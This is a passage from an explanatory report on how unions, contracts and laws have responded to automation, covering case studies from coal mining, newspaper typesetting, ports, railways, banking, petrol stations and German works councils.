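Weir compared the West Coast agreement to an earlier coal agreement that had no job or income guarantee. In 1950, after years of strikes, the United Mine Workers under John L. Lewis signed a national contract with the soft-coal companies. Lewis had long argued that it was better to have fewer, well-paid miners working with machines than many poor ones. The companies could mechanise freely, and they paid 30 cents per ton into the union's welfare and retirement fund, rising to 40 cents in 1952.

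The fund paid for pensions and medical care, and in the 1950s it built ten hospitals in Appalachian mining districts that had few good ones. Over the same decade, mine employment fell from about 416,000 in 1950 to 169,000 in 1960, while output per miner per day rose from 6.8 tons to 12.8.

Falling demand for coal also reduced mining jobs. Railways switched to diesel and households to oil and gas, so output fell by about a fifth. If output per miner had stayed at its 1950 level, the 1960 output would have required roughly 334,000 miners. By this rough calculation, falling demand accounts for about a third of the lost jobs and higher productivity for the rest. Without the machines, though, coal would have cost more and might have lost even more customers.

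The fund ran into trouble because its income depended on tonnage. At 40 cents a ton, full payment by every company would have raised $206 million on the output of 1950 but only $166 million on that of 1960. Many small mines paid little or nothing. In 1960 the fund withdrew medical cover from miners who had been out of work for more than a year, so those who had lost most from mechanisation were among the first to lose their benefits. It then cut the monthly pension from $100 to $75 and gave up its hospitals.

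A levy per ton also gave the union a financial reason to help the most mechanised companies grow, because the union received money for every extra ton, however few miners dug it. The West Coast levy created a similar interest, but there the attrition guarantee prevented employers from simply dismissing the A-men.

### Sweden's job security councils

Swedish unions and employers have set up job security councils, funds that help people after dismissal and leave the employer free to cut jobs. The first large council, for white-collar staff in private companies, started in 1974, and one for private-sector manual workers followed in 2004. Employers covered by the agreements pay roughly 0.3% of their wage bill, whether or not they dismiss anyone.

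A worker who is made redundant gets a personal adviser, often while still working out her notice. The adviser helps her look for jobs and can arrange short courses. Some older workers also receive a supplement to their unemployment benefit.

An insurer that replaces 100 clerks with software pays the council no more than one that keeps them all. The levy therefore adds nothing to the cost of dismissal, and it may even speed up automation, since unions have less reason to resist when their members can expect help. The employer that cuts jobs pays for severance, whereas the councils spread the cost over all employers, so workers can get help even if their own company has run out of money.

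The OECD reported in 2015 that about 85% of displaced Swedish workers found a new job within a year, one of the highest rates among its members. The effect of the job security councils is hard to separate from that of Sweden's long notice periods and usually plentiful vacancies. The councils' help is also better suited to people who can move to a similar job than to people whose whole occupation is disappearing, because short courses rarely prepare anyone for a new profession.

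A 2022 reform tried to address this weakness through a national version of the dockers' bargain. Unions and employers agreed to looser rules on dismissal, and the state began to fund longer retraining, with grants for up to a year of study that covered up to 80% of pay, subject to a ceiling. The state also extended basic advice to workers whose employers had signed no agreement. But grant applicants must have worked for at least eight of the previous 14 years, so most recent graduates do not qualify.

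## Agreements that forbid or limit machines

Sweden's councils help people after an employer has decided to automate. Other unions have tried to restrict the decision itself, through contracts that ban a machine or specify who operates it. The West Coast dockers sold most of their rules of this kind in 1960. Newspaper typesetters, Indian bank clerks and the East Coast dockers kept theirs longer, with very different results.

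### What the clauses restrict

| Type of clause | Example | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | East Coast ports: no container equipment without human involvement | Use equipment that needs a person for a small part of the job |
| Union consent | New York newspapers from 1965 | Pay the union to agree |
| Limits on the number or type of machines | Indian banks from 1983 | Get more out of the machines it is allowed |
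| Work reserved for a trade | West German typesetters from 1978 | Employ fewer people from that trade |
| Fixed staffing | East Coast ports from 2025: usually one operator per new yard crane | Buy machines that save space or time |

A single contract can combine several of these. The 2024–2030 *Master Contract* between the East Coast port employers (the United States Maritime Alliance, or USMX) and the dockers' union, the ILA, also reserves work for the union's members. Keeping time sheets remains their job even if an employer uses a computer for it, and so does repairing cranes, whether they run on diesel, batteries or hydrogen. A shipping line that sells its chassis, the trailers that carry containers, must make the buyer promise to keep using ILA mechanics until September 2030.

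A court or an arbitrator can enforce a clause restricting machines while the contract lasts. When the contract expires, the union needs another way to make the employer renew the clause, usually the threat of a strike. That threat works best where a stoppage immediately costs the employer a lot of money. For example, a newspaper publisher can't sell a missed edition later, and a shipowner has to keep paying for an idle ship.

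The threat is weaker if the employer can find other people to do the work. Typesetters spent years learning their trade, so a newspaper couldn't easily replace them, but any typist could use a computer keyboard. The union also needs to keep the work from moving to a rival firm, another port or a new building that the contract doesn't cover.

### New York: the printers sell their veto

Newspapers in three countries adopted much the same typesetting technology within about a decade, but their unions responded differently. Before that, operators typed each article on a Linotype, which cast lines of type in hot lead. Ferlemann (1980), in *Rationalisierung und Humanisierung*, puts the Linotype's output at about 8,000 characters an hour, compared with several hundred thousand for the phototypesetting machines that replaced it. Computers also let journalists and advertising clerks type text straight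 into the system, which left typesetters with little to do.

The New York printers belonged to Typographical Union No. 6, known as Big Six. Under one union rule, if an advertiser supplied a finished advertisement, the printers set it again and discarded the result. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* takes its title from this rule. In 1965, after a 114-day strike in 1962–63, the publishers also bargained away their right to introduce new forms of automation.

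When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the printers' union, Big Six, demanded half the savings in wages in return for its consent, and the paper got rid of the machine, according to Time's *Unions*. The journalists' union worried that any jobs on the new machines would go to the printers, and demanded a similar veto.

By 1967 four of the city's seven big daily papers had closed. Television and the move to the suburbs were hurting newspapers everywhere, so the printers' rules were not solely to blame. The closures left the union with fewer employers to bargain with.

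In May 1974 the printers' union, Big Six, struck the Daily News and discovered that the paper could print two million copies a day without any printers, according to History of Information. Two months later the union gave up its veto over automation in exchange for guaranteed jobs for 1,785 printers, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to Time's *The Press*. The Times set an issue on its 160 Linotypes for the last time on July 2, 1978.

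The publishers had reasons to pay so much, even though a strike had just shown how little they needed the printers. The union still had its contractual rights, and the cost of the guarantee would fall as printers retired or died, while the savings from the machines would continue. The Times had first planned to computerise in 1964, so the veto may have delayed it by up to 14 years. The real delay was probably shorter, because the computers of 1964 could do much less.

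The Washington Post, which had about 1,000 printers, gave a similar lifetime guarantee the same year, according to APWU (2003). These promises could last a long time. In Detroit, after a strike that began in 1995, the newspapers offered about 90 printers with lifetime guarantees $70,000 each to retire, according to CWA, the union the printers had joined. If everyone had accepted, the offer would have cost $6.3 million plus health insurance. The guarantees did not help young people who might have become printers, because the trade stopped recruiting.

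### West Germany: the printers keep the keyboards for a while

In the late 1960s, the West German printers' union expected a recession and accepted a pay rise 3% lower than it might have won, in return for protection against rationalisation. Ferlemann, an official of the union, writes that the recession never came and nobody used the agreement. Employers bought new machinery during the boom, and the industry lost about 40,000 jobs in a decade.

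The union changed its approach in 1976 and demanded that skilled printers do whatever typesetting work remained. Publishers could now type their own text and send the printing firm a disk, so a contract with printing firms alone would have pushed the work into publishers' offices. The union therefore insisted on one agreement that also bound newspaper and magazine publishers, which meant three employers' associations had to negotiate with four workers' organisations. According to Ferlemann, the negotiations took about three years.

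Reaching the agreement also took a strike. The union began with four newspaper plants on February 28, 1978 and later added four more newspapers and magazines (Hensche 2019, *Arbeitskämpfe in der Druckindustrie*). The employers responded with lockouts, which became nationwide and indefinite on March 14. The two sides settled on March 20. A federal court later found the nationwide lockout disproportionate and therefore unlawful.

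The settlement gave skilled printers first claim on typesetting work for eight years after a firm introduced the new system. Publishers could not make journalists take over the typesetters' job. The settlement also set rules on breaks and eye tests for everyone who worked at a screen, including people who had never been printers.

The affected departments had employed more than 50,000 people, and most of those jobs eventually disappeared. But Hensche, who later led the printers' union and so is not a neutral source, credits the agreement with largely preventing dismissals and giving the trade time to develop into a new occupation, the media designer. Dostal (1988), writing for the German labour research institute IAB, also concluded that union contracts had softened the job losses, though he noted that rising output had helped and that the union had to strike several times to win its terms.

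Those strikes were expensive. A pay dispute in 1976 had already cost the union DM 33 million, about three quarters of its assets, and after 1978 it needed money from other unions. In 1989 a ten-day strike stopped the employers from ending the staffing rules. Around the same time, though, some large printing firms found that they could escape the contract by leaving the employers' association. The term they objected to was a ban on regular Saturday work.

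### London: refusal, then Wapping

The London typesetters' union, the National Graphical Association, insisted that only its members use the keyboards, though it didn't object to computers themselves. The owner of The Times and The Sunday Times wanted journalists and advertising staff to type directly into the system, and closed both papers on December 1, 1978 to pressure the union to agree. They stayed closed for nearly a year. The company lost about £40 million and reopened them without winning that agreement.

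Rupert Murdoch bought the papers in 1981 and prepared more carefully. His company, News International, built a printing plant at Wapping in east London, officially for a new evening paper, and staffed it with help from the electricians' union. On January 24, 1986, about 5,500 print workers went on strike, and the company dismissed them all. Within days it was printing its four national titles at Wapping and sending them out by lorry, because railway workers might have refused to carry them.

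The printers had lost every source of bargaining power they held in 1978. Electricians and journalists could produce the paper without them, and the printers did not control the new building. British law also let an employer dismiss strikers without facing unfair dismissal claims, as long as it dismissed all of them. When one of the print unions tried to stop distribution, a court seized its assets.

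In mid-1986 the workers rejected an offer of about £50 million, or roughly £9,000 each. The strike collapsed in February 1987, and London's other national papers introduced direct typing within a few years.

| | New York | West Germany | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Agreement, July 1974 | Agreement, March 1978 | Mass dismissal, January 1986 |
| Workers involved | 1,785 with guaranteed jobs | Over 50,000 jobs in the affected departments | About 5,500 dismissed |
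| What the workers got | A job until they chose to leave | First claim on typesetting for eight years, and few dismissals | Severance for many, after a year on strike |
| Main cost | Wages for people the papers no longer needed | Three weeks of strikes and lockouts | About £40 million lost in 1978–79, then the year-long dispute at Wapping |

The London printers' victory in 1979 probably made their later defeat worse, because it suggested to them that they could hold out indefinitely and to owners that negotiating was pointless. The New York printers got a similar warning from the Daily News, but they still had a veto to bargain with and traded it away within weeks. The Germans were the most successful at preventing employers from moving work elsewhere, because the publishers who might have taken it had signed the same agreement.

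None of the three unions kept the machines out permanently or saved the trade, but they could influence who left, when, and with how much money.

### Indian banks: limits without competitors

Indian bank unions were able to slow computerisation for most of two decades, mainly because their employers had few competitors. The government had nationalised the largest banks in 1969 and 1980 and licensed almost no new ones. A single settlement between the Indian Banks' Association and the national unions could therefore cover most of the industry, and customers tired of waiting for clerks to update paper ledgers had few other banks to choose from.

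The main settlements date from 1983, 1987 and 1993. At first, busy branches could use ledger-posting machines, which recorded transactions electronically but were not connected to other branches. Larger computers were for regional and head offices. The banks paid an allowance to staff who operated the machines and promised that nobody would lose a job because of them. The later settlements loosened the limits, and the 1993 one opened the way to fully computerised branches and networks between them.

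By then the state-owned banks were well behind. The private banks that India began to license in the mid-1990s started out with computerised branches, while customers of a state bank could usually withdraw money only at the branch that held their account. In March 2005, nearly 22 years after the first settlement, about 71% of state-owned banks' branches were fully computerised, but only about 11% were on a central system that let customers use any branch.

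The unions were only partly responsible for this. Many branches were in villages with poor telephone lines and unreliable electricity, and state-owned banks bought equipment slowly. The limits had largely ended by 2005, so the later figures partly reflect the time banks took to catch up.

The limits ended gradually, without a union defeat like the one at Wapping. Competition from the new private banks gave staff a reason to want better systems. In the late 1990s the Central Vigilance Commission, the Indian government's anti-corruption body, told state-owned banks to computerise 70% of their business by January 2001, partly because paper ledgers made fraud easy to hide. The banks then paid about 100,000 employees, roughly one in nine, to leave voluntarily in 2000–01.

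The arrangement worked well for existing workers. They kept secure jobs for years, and many left with a payment. Customers bore much of the burden through slow service. Such an arrangement is hard to copy in an industry that new firms can enter freely.

### The East Coast dockers' contract

The ILA is in a stronger position than the printers were, because one contract covers container ports from Maine to Texas. A shipping line can't avoid a strike in New York by sending its ships to Savannah if the dockers there are on strike too.

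The union's 2018 settlement, reproduced in ILA (2018), banned fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those "devoid of human interaction". Employers could introduce semi-automated equipment only after both sides had agreed on staffing and protection for the workforce. If local talks failed, the dispute went through a series of committees for up to 165 days. The settlement provided no way to break a deadlock after that, so in practice the union could block a machine by continuing to disagree.

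Even so, some ports already used semi-automated rail-mounted gantry cranes. These stack containers in the yard, mostly under software control, with a person guiding some of the movements from an office. Virginia has had them since 2007 and the port of New York and New Jersey since 2014. Dennis Daggett, a union vice-president, argued that 95% of the work these cranes do is fully automated. If that is right, a ban on equipment that runs without any human involvement does not cover most of the automation that matters to dockers.

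On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 dockers walked out. Brice (2024) reports in *The dockworkers' strike ends for now* that the union's president, Harold Daggett, demanded "absolute airtight language that there will be no automation or semi-automation". The strike ended after three days, when the employers offered to raise top pay by 62% over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour. According to Fortune (2025), the pay deal depended on the two sides reaching an agreement about automation by January 15.

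In November the union broke off talks because the employers were still asking for semi-automated equipment (Angell, 2024, *Zero automation tolerance*). President-elect Donald Trump publicly backed the union in December, and the two sides settled on January 8, 2025. By the union's count, nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract (FreightWaves, *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports*).

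The contract keeps the ban on full automation until September 2030 and adds one on remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. An employer must notify the union before buying any new technology. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree, and a joint committee has another 30. If both fail, an arbitrator makes a binding decision.

That last step is a significant concession by the union. Under the 2018 terms an employer could wait indefinitely for an agreement, but now it can expect a decision after roughly seven months plus the length of the hearing. The union gave up something close to a veto on semi-automated equipment in exchange for a delay and a say over staffing. The Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* (2025), written before the text was public, repeated mistaken reports that the old wording on automation would continue.

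The staffing rule could still discourage some purchases. It requires at least one operator for each new yard crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. If software let one person handle four cranes, a terminal with 20 could manage with five operators but would have to employ 20. At the current top rate of $54 an hour, the 15 extra operators would cost about $1.7 million a year for each full-time shift. The employer can still benefit from stacking containers more tightly, which may be the main reason to buy the cranes on a crowded site.

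The contract sets a minimum crew for these cranes and leaves most other staffing to negotiation. Early reports that employers would have to hire new workers whenever they introduced technology seem overstated.

A terminal that breaks the technology rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for dockers. Over a year that comes to $3.65 million, about what 32 dockers earn at the top rate without overtime, so a terminal that could replace several hundred dockers might consider the penalty worth paying. The union also has a stronger penalty: it may withhold labour if the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, even though the contract otherwise forbids strikes.

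The contract also raised pay for newer dockers. Recruits now start at $30 an hour, up from $20 under the previous contract, and reach the top rate after four years instead of six. This is unusual, since the other agreements in this section mostly protected existing workers.

### Do automated ports work better?

US ports use less automation than large foreign ones. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, compared the ten largest US container ports with ten big ports abroad. All twenty had automated gates at one or more terminals, but the foreign ports were ahead in most other software. All ten of them used AI or machine learning, compared with five of the US ports. Nine used digital twins, which are continuously updated computer models of a port's equipment, compared with one US port. There were also wide gaps in heavy equipment:

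| Equipment at one or more terminals | US ports | Foreign ports |
|---|---|---|
| Automated yard cranes | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Driverless vehicles for moving containers | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Union contracts explain only part of the gap. Some terminal operators told GAO that they had avoided automated equipment because they expected union resistance, or that staffing rules reduced the savings. But the foreign ports were also larger and moved more containers directly from ship to ship, which is easier to automate than loading trucks. One industry source estimated that a terminal needs at least 2.5 to 3 million standard containers a year to justify the investment, more than most US ports handle. The US ports on the list include some on the West Coast, where the dockers' contract has allowed automation since 2008.

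Large foreign ports are also atypical. A 2021 study by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, counted 53 terminals worldwide with some automation, about 4% of global capacity. It found automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones, as Hansa (2021) reports. A later review by the Spanish transport research centre CENIT found signs that they were less productive, though CENIT's researchers expect better technology to change that, according to ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals*.

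GAO mostly heard the same in its interviews. Two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional machines after several years. Another said automation had doubled its terminal's capacity and made it the most productive in the country, although the machines broke down more often. GAO found too little published research to draw broad conclusions.

The ban on full automation has probably cost the East Coast little so far. Operators told GAO that automated handling equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it may be worn out. None of the ten ports had remotely operated ship cranes for the new ban to remove. If the machines improved, the bans would cost much more, and employers could then offer more to end the bans when the contract expires in 2030.

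Automation can make a terminal more profitable even if containers move no faster, provided the terminal needs fewer dockers. According to SupplyChainBrain, the Economic Roundtable estimated in a study for the West Coast union that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, or roughly 600. Employers dispute that loss in their study of the same ports.

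*Container Terminal Automation*, from Port Economics, Management and Policy, reports that early adopters underestimated some benefits of automation, including freedom from labour disputes. Each strike to keep machines out makes a union's ban more credible, but it also gives the employer another reason to want a terminal that can run without dockers.

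## Laws that require a human to do the job

The East Coast dockers' ban on fully automated terminals expires in September 2030 and binds only the employers that signed it. A law can require every firm in an industry to use a human worker indefinitely, with or without a union. Unlike dismissal law, such staffing laws protect the job rather than the person who holds it. An employer may dismiss the current worker but must hire another, so the law also helps people who have not yet entered the trade.

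Severance is a one-off expense that a large enough saving will cover. A staffing law removes the yearly saving on wages, so even a very cheap machine never pays for itself unless it offers some other benefit. The law also stops start-ups from undercutting older firms by opening without staff, although customers may switch to a different kind of business that the law doesn't cover.

Supporters usually defend these laws on grounds of safety or quality, because customers or taxpayers pay for work that the employer considers unnecessary. Sometimes they have no other option, as with the US railway regulator, which can make rules to protect safety but not to save jobs.

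### Firemen without a fire

From the early 1900s, many US states passed full-crew laws, which set a minimum crew for trains. Arkansas required six men on most long freight trains from 1907, even if the train had air brakes and automatic couplers, which had replaced much of the brakemen's work. Railways challenged the Arkansas laws repeatedly, and the Supreme Court upheld them each time. In 1968 a lower court's finding that the extra men added little to safety did not change the outcome, because the Supreme Court left that judgment to the legislature.

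The longest dispute was about firemen, who tended the fire on steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives had no fire, but in 1937 the railways agreed with the firemen's union to put a fireman on most of them. The concession seemed small because there were few diesels. According to *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*, the union expected about 700 extra jobs, and one estimate put the cost at $445,000 a year. Diesels then replaced steam locomotives, and by 1963 about 33,000 firemen were riding on diesel freight and yard locomotives, *Time* reported.

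The firemen's union argued that a fireman watched the track and could take over if the engineer fell ill. A presidential commission concluded in February 1962 that freight and yard trains rarely needed a fireman for safety, as the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969) recounts. The railways accepted the commission's proposals as a basis for talks, but the unions did not. To prevent a national strike, Congress passed a law on August 28, 1963 that sent the dispute to an arbitration board of union, management and impartial members. This was the first time Congress had imposed arbitration in peacetime.

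The board ruled, with both union members dissenting, that the railways could eliminate 90% of the firemen's jobs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963). Firemen with at least ten years' service could stay until they retired or left. Those with two to ten years could keep working unless the railway offered them a comparable job, and more recent recruits could receive severance. A yard locomotive could run without a fireman only if it had a working dead-man control, which stops the engine if the driver becomes incapacitated. The unions asked a federal court to set the ruling aside, but the judge, Holtzoff (1964), refused.

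The award did not override state full-crew laws, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1966, so the railways appealed to voters, who ended or weakened these laws in California in 1964 and Washington in 1966. The award expired after two years and the dispute resumed. In 1972 the two sides agreed to phase out most of the remaining posts by attrition, while some firemen's jobs became training posts for future engineers. In 1985, 26 years after diesels replaced the last steam locomotives, about 5,000 jobs were left and another presidential board recommended ending them by attrition too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen’s Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*.

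### What the firemen's rules cost

The rules kept most firemen's jobs in place for at least five years after the railways finished switching to diesel in 1959, and the last ones for more than 26 years. If there were 33,000 unneeded firemen throughout 1959–64, the railways paid for 165,000 worker-years of unnecessary work. If the number then fell steadily to 5,000 by 1985, the total rises to about 564,000 worker-years. At an assumed $7,000 a year per fireman, the cost is between $1.2 billion and $3.9 billion in 1963 dollars. The true cost is probably nearer the lower figure, because many jobs were cut soon after the award and some later firemen were learning to drive trains.

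At $7,000 each, 33,000 firemen cost $231 million a year, or about 2.4% of the large railways' revenue in 1963. The railways said work rules of all kinds cost them $500 million a year, according to Time's *Railroads*, but that figure came from a publicity campaign. Union contracts required most of the firemen's jobs, since many states had no full-crew law. Rosenberg Daneri (2026), in a legal history of the Penn Central railway's merger and bankruptcy, traces the period's rigid work rules to both legislation and contracts.

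The rules did not stop the railways from buying diesels, which saved enough on fuel and repairs to be worth buying even with an idle man in the cab. They slowed job cuts much more than the switch to diesel.

Crew rules also did little for total railway employment, which fell from 2 million in 1920 to 780,000 in 1960. By 1991 it had fallen to 225,000, although the railways hauled more tonnage than in 1955, according to a Los Angeles Times column, *Rail Strike's a Farce, So Let's Arbitrate*. Part of the decline came from losing traffic to trucks, cars and planes, which crew rules could not reverse.

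### The federal two-person rule

Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, usually an engineer to drive and a conductor to manage the train. The next step was a crew of one. In July 2013, an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, killing 47 people. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019 under the first Trump administration, and revived it in 2022. Over 98.5% of the roughly 13,500 public comments supported the new proposal.

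The final rule took effect in June 2024. It requires at least two crew members by default but lets railways run trains with one under certain conditions:

| Railway | How it can use a one-person crew |
|---|---|
| Small or regional, no hazardous cargo | Notify the FRA, adopt safety rules and fit an alerter, which stops the train if the engineer doesn't respond |
| Small or regional, hazardous cargo | The same, if it had run the service with one person for at least two years before the rule; otherwise it needs approval |
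| Largest freight railways | Get approval by showing that one person would be at least as safe as two |

Six railways and two trade associations challenged the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) rule on train crew size. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule by two votes to one on August 11, 2026, in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The judges disagreed about how much evidence a safety rule needs. The FRA had no statistics showing that one-person crews have more accidents. It relied on research about how crews work together, testimony about near misses, a rise in accidents caused by human error, and the length of trains, which now sometimes reaches nearly three miles. The majority held that a regulator does not have to wait for enough crashes to prove that one-person crews are more dangerous. Judge Elizabeth Branch, dissenting,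 objected that the FRA had not identified a single accident caused by having one crew member instead of two.

They also disagreed about cost. The FRA estimated $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for applications and other compliance work. It counted no extra wages, because the largest railways already ran their main-line trains with at least two people. The railways said the main cost was the savings they would have made by switching to one-person crews. The majority called this speculation, since the railways could still apply for approval to switch.

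The rule will save few conductors' jobs if approval is easy to get, and could cost far more than $6.6 million if it is hard to get. Employing just 1,000 conductors at $100,000 a year each would cost $1 billion over ten years. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* treats safety as a pretext and notes that Congress has declined to set a minimum crew. Unions plainly want the jobs, but that doesn't make the safety concern false. A second person can set hand brakes or clear a blocked crossing, which software in the cab can't do.

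The rule remains in force. After the ruling, the trade associations said they were considering their options, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*. They can't count on the government to drop the rule, because the second Trump administration defended it in court. The engineers' union, BLET, publicly thanked the administration for doing so.

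### Petrol stations that must have attendants

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, both citing the risk of fire. Self-service spread through the rest of the country, mostly from the 1970s, and the fire argument weakened as millions of drivers filled their own tanks without trouble. New Jersey still has its ban. Oregon relaxed its ban for rural counties in the 2010s and ended it in 2023, though stations in the more populous counties must still staff at least half their pumps and charge the same price at all of them.

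Comparing prices between states is misleading, because low fuel taxes kept New Jersey's petrol unusually cheap for decades despite its self-service ban. Oregon's rural reform gives better evidence, since prices there can be compared with those in places where the rules didn't change. The economist Vitor Melo estimated that the reform lowered prices by about 4 cents a gallon. A driver who buys 500 gallons a year would save $20, which is too little for most people to campaign over.

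The effect on jobs is harder to measure. Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek used US census data from 1977 to 1992 and found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than similar full-service ones. By Melo's estimate, a ban on self-service brings a station that sells 100,000 gallons a month an extra $48,000 a year, enough to pay roughly one full-time attendant a modest wage. Customers therefore seem to pay about what the work costs. They get a service in return, though many would rather save the 4 cents a gallon.

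Brazil has banned self-service fuel pumps nationwide since January 2000. The pumps were not yet common there, so the ban preserved an existing occupation, usually estimated at about 500,000 attendants. Because the ban covers the whole country, its effect can't be measured by comparing Brazilian states with and without it.

### Brazil's constitutional promise

Article 7 of Brazil's 1988 constitution lists "protection in the face of automation, in the form of the law" among workers' rights. The phrase "in the form of the law" left the details to Congress, which has never passed a general law to define them. When the prosecutor-general took Congress to court over this, its two chambers defended themselves by listing 19 bills on the subject, the earliest from 1988, none of which had become law.

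In *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73* (October 2025), Brazil's supreme court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal, ruled unanimously that Congress's failure to legislate to protect workers from automation was unconstitutional, and gave it 24 months to do so. But the court also held that this protection cannot mean limiting technological progress, because the constitution also promotes innovation and free enterprise. It suggested training and a stronger safety net for the unemployed.

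A Brazilian worker replaced by software therefore can't yet rely on the clause to keep her job, and any law that follows will probably help people after they lose their jobs. The court set no fallback in case Congress misses the deadline. Its reasoning is also somewhat at odds with the ban on self-service pumps, which does limit a technology, though the case was not about that law.

### California reserves some work for people

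In September 2026 California's governor signed several laws that reserve work for humans, alongside SB 947 on automated dismissals and SB 951 on layoff notices. The table's middle column follows the summaries by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which backed the laws. The last column lists ways to save labour that such a ban would not prevent, though other laws or contracts might.

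| Law | What it requires or forbids | What it appears to leave open |
|---|---|---|
| SB 928 | California State University may not replace faculty with AI | Larger classes, AI marking, not refilling posts for other reasons |
| AB 2148 | Public school employees and contractors must be people | Fewer staff who use AI tutors or office software |
| AB 1979 | Licensed professionals, not AI, must make clinical decisions | AI recommendations, with each clinician reviewing more cases |
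| AB 1609 | Businesses must provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request | AI answering first, and human staff in cheaper places |

These laws reserve a role for a person but don't set how many people an employer must have. Suppose a university has 40 lecturers who each teach 100 students. If AI takes over marking and routine questions, the university might need only 25 lecturers, each teaching 160 students. A person would still teach every course, but 15 posts would be gone. The university might have to show that it had not "replaced" anyone with AI, but that question would be hard to settle if it let the posts lapse as people retired.

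California's older rule for hospital nurses differs in that it sets minimum staffing ratios. Since 2004 hospitals have had to provide at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care, and since 2005 at least one for every five on general medical and surgical wards. A general ward with 20 patients must therefore have at least four nurses, regardless of the software it uses. Such ratios protect more jobs than the 2026 laws are likely to, but they also make it harder for hospitals to benefit from technology that reduces the work.

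Of these laws, the customer service law comes closest to covering ordinary private office work. If 10,000 people contact a company in a day and 1,000 ask for a human, the company needs enough staff for those 1,000. If better AI led fewer people to ask, the company could legally employ fewer staff. SB 928 and AB 2148 cover public institutions, which are easier to regulate because they can't move to another state and taxpayers pay the expense.

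### A driver for the driverless truck

California's legislature also voted twice to require a trained human safety operator in autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, which includes most commercial trucks. Governor Newsom vetoed the bills in 2023 and 2024, arguing that the state's vehicle regulators could already handle safety. Under either bill, a company could still have let software do all the driving and paid the operator to watch, perhaps for less than a driver earns.

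The requirement would still have removed much of the saving, since drivers' pay and benefits make up roughly two fifths of the cost of running a truck in the United States. But one state can't protect long-distance drivers outside its borders. Texas allows trucks to run with nobody on board, so a company could use driverless trucks there and put a person in the cab only for the California part of the trip.

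Rules for one industry can also help its rivals. In the crew-size case, the railways' trade association relied on a study of the risk that driverless trucks could undercut trains that still needed a crew of two. If shippers moved freight to those trucks, the railways would need fewer trains, and the conductors the crew rule protects would lose work anyway.

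## Works councils and worker directors

Co-determination lets workers' representatives take part in each company's decisions, so the same software can lead to dismissals in one office and retraining in another. A staffing law, by contrast, applies the same requirement to every employer in an industry.

German law gives works councils and worker directors unusually strong rights. Workers can elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent employees, but many never do. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) report in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* that 41% of German workers had a council at their workplace in 2015. The share was 9% at workplaces with 5 to 50 employees and 89% at those with more than 500.

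A works council gets its power from the Works Constitution Act, which gives it much stronger rights on some matters than on others. Unlike a union, it may not call a strike, and it usually can't negotiate wages, which unions settle with employers.

### What a German works council can stop

The table runs from the weakest rights to the strongest, using the English text of the act from the Federal Ministry of Justice.

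| Matter | What the council can do | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| New technology, including AI (section 90) | See the plans and discuss them | The employer decides |
| Dismissing a worker (section 102) | Object within a week, on set grounds | The employer can dismiss her anyway, but she can usually keep working while she sues |
| Whether and how to make a major change (sections 111–112) | Negotiate | The employer decides, once it has tried to reach agreement |
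| Compensation for a major change (section 112) | Negotiate a social plan | A conciliation committee decides |
| Training when a change makes workers' skills insufficient (section 97) | Help decide on the training | A conciliation committee decides |
| Systems that can monitor staff (section 87) | Refuse consent | A conciliation committee decides, and the employer must wait |

The employer and the council each appoint half the ordinary members of the conciliation committee, and together they choose an independent chair. If they can't agree, the labour court appoints one. The members first vote without the chair, who votes only if there is a tie, so the chair is likely to decide a bitter dispute. The employer pays the committee's costs, which gives it a reason to settle earlier.

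German works councils' right to refuse consent covers technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends, according to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms. German courts have applied the rule to an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet. Most office AI records who used it and when, so the rule would probably cover it too.

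The council's strongest right over technology protects workers' privacy rather than their jobs. The right to training comes closer to protecting jobs, since workers who have learned new skills are more useful to their employer, but the right doesn't oblige the employer to have a job for them afterwards.

The terms of an agreement on monitoring or training continue to apply after it expires, until the two sides make a new one. This makes such agreements more durable than a union's ban on machines, which expires with the contract.

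### An AI agent goes to the conciliation committee

Suppose a German insurer has 600 employees at one site. It wants an AI agent to process claims and expects to dismiss 70 of its 100 claims clerks.

The insurer must show the council its plans early enough for the council's suggestions to influence them. The council can bring in an AI expert at the insurer's expense, and since 2021 it has not had to prove that it needs one. It can also propose alternatives to dismissal, such as shorter hours or retraining. The insurer must discuss these proposals and give written reasons if it considers them inadequate, but it can reject them.

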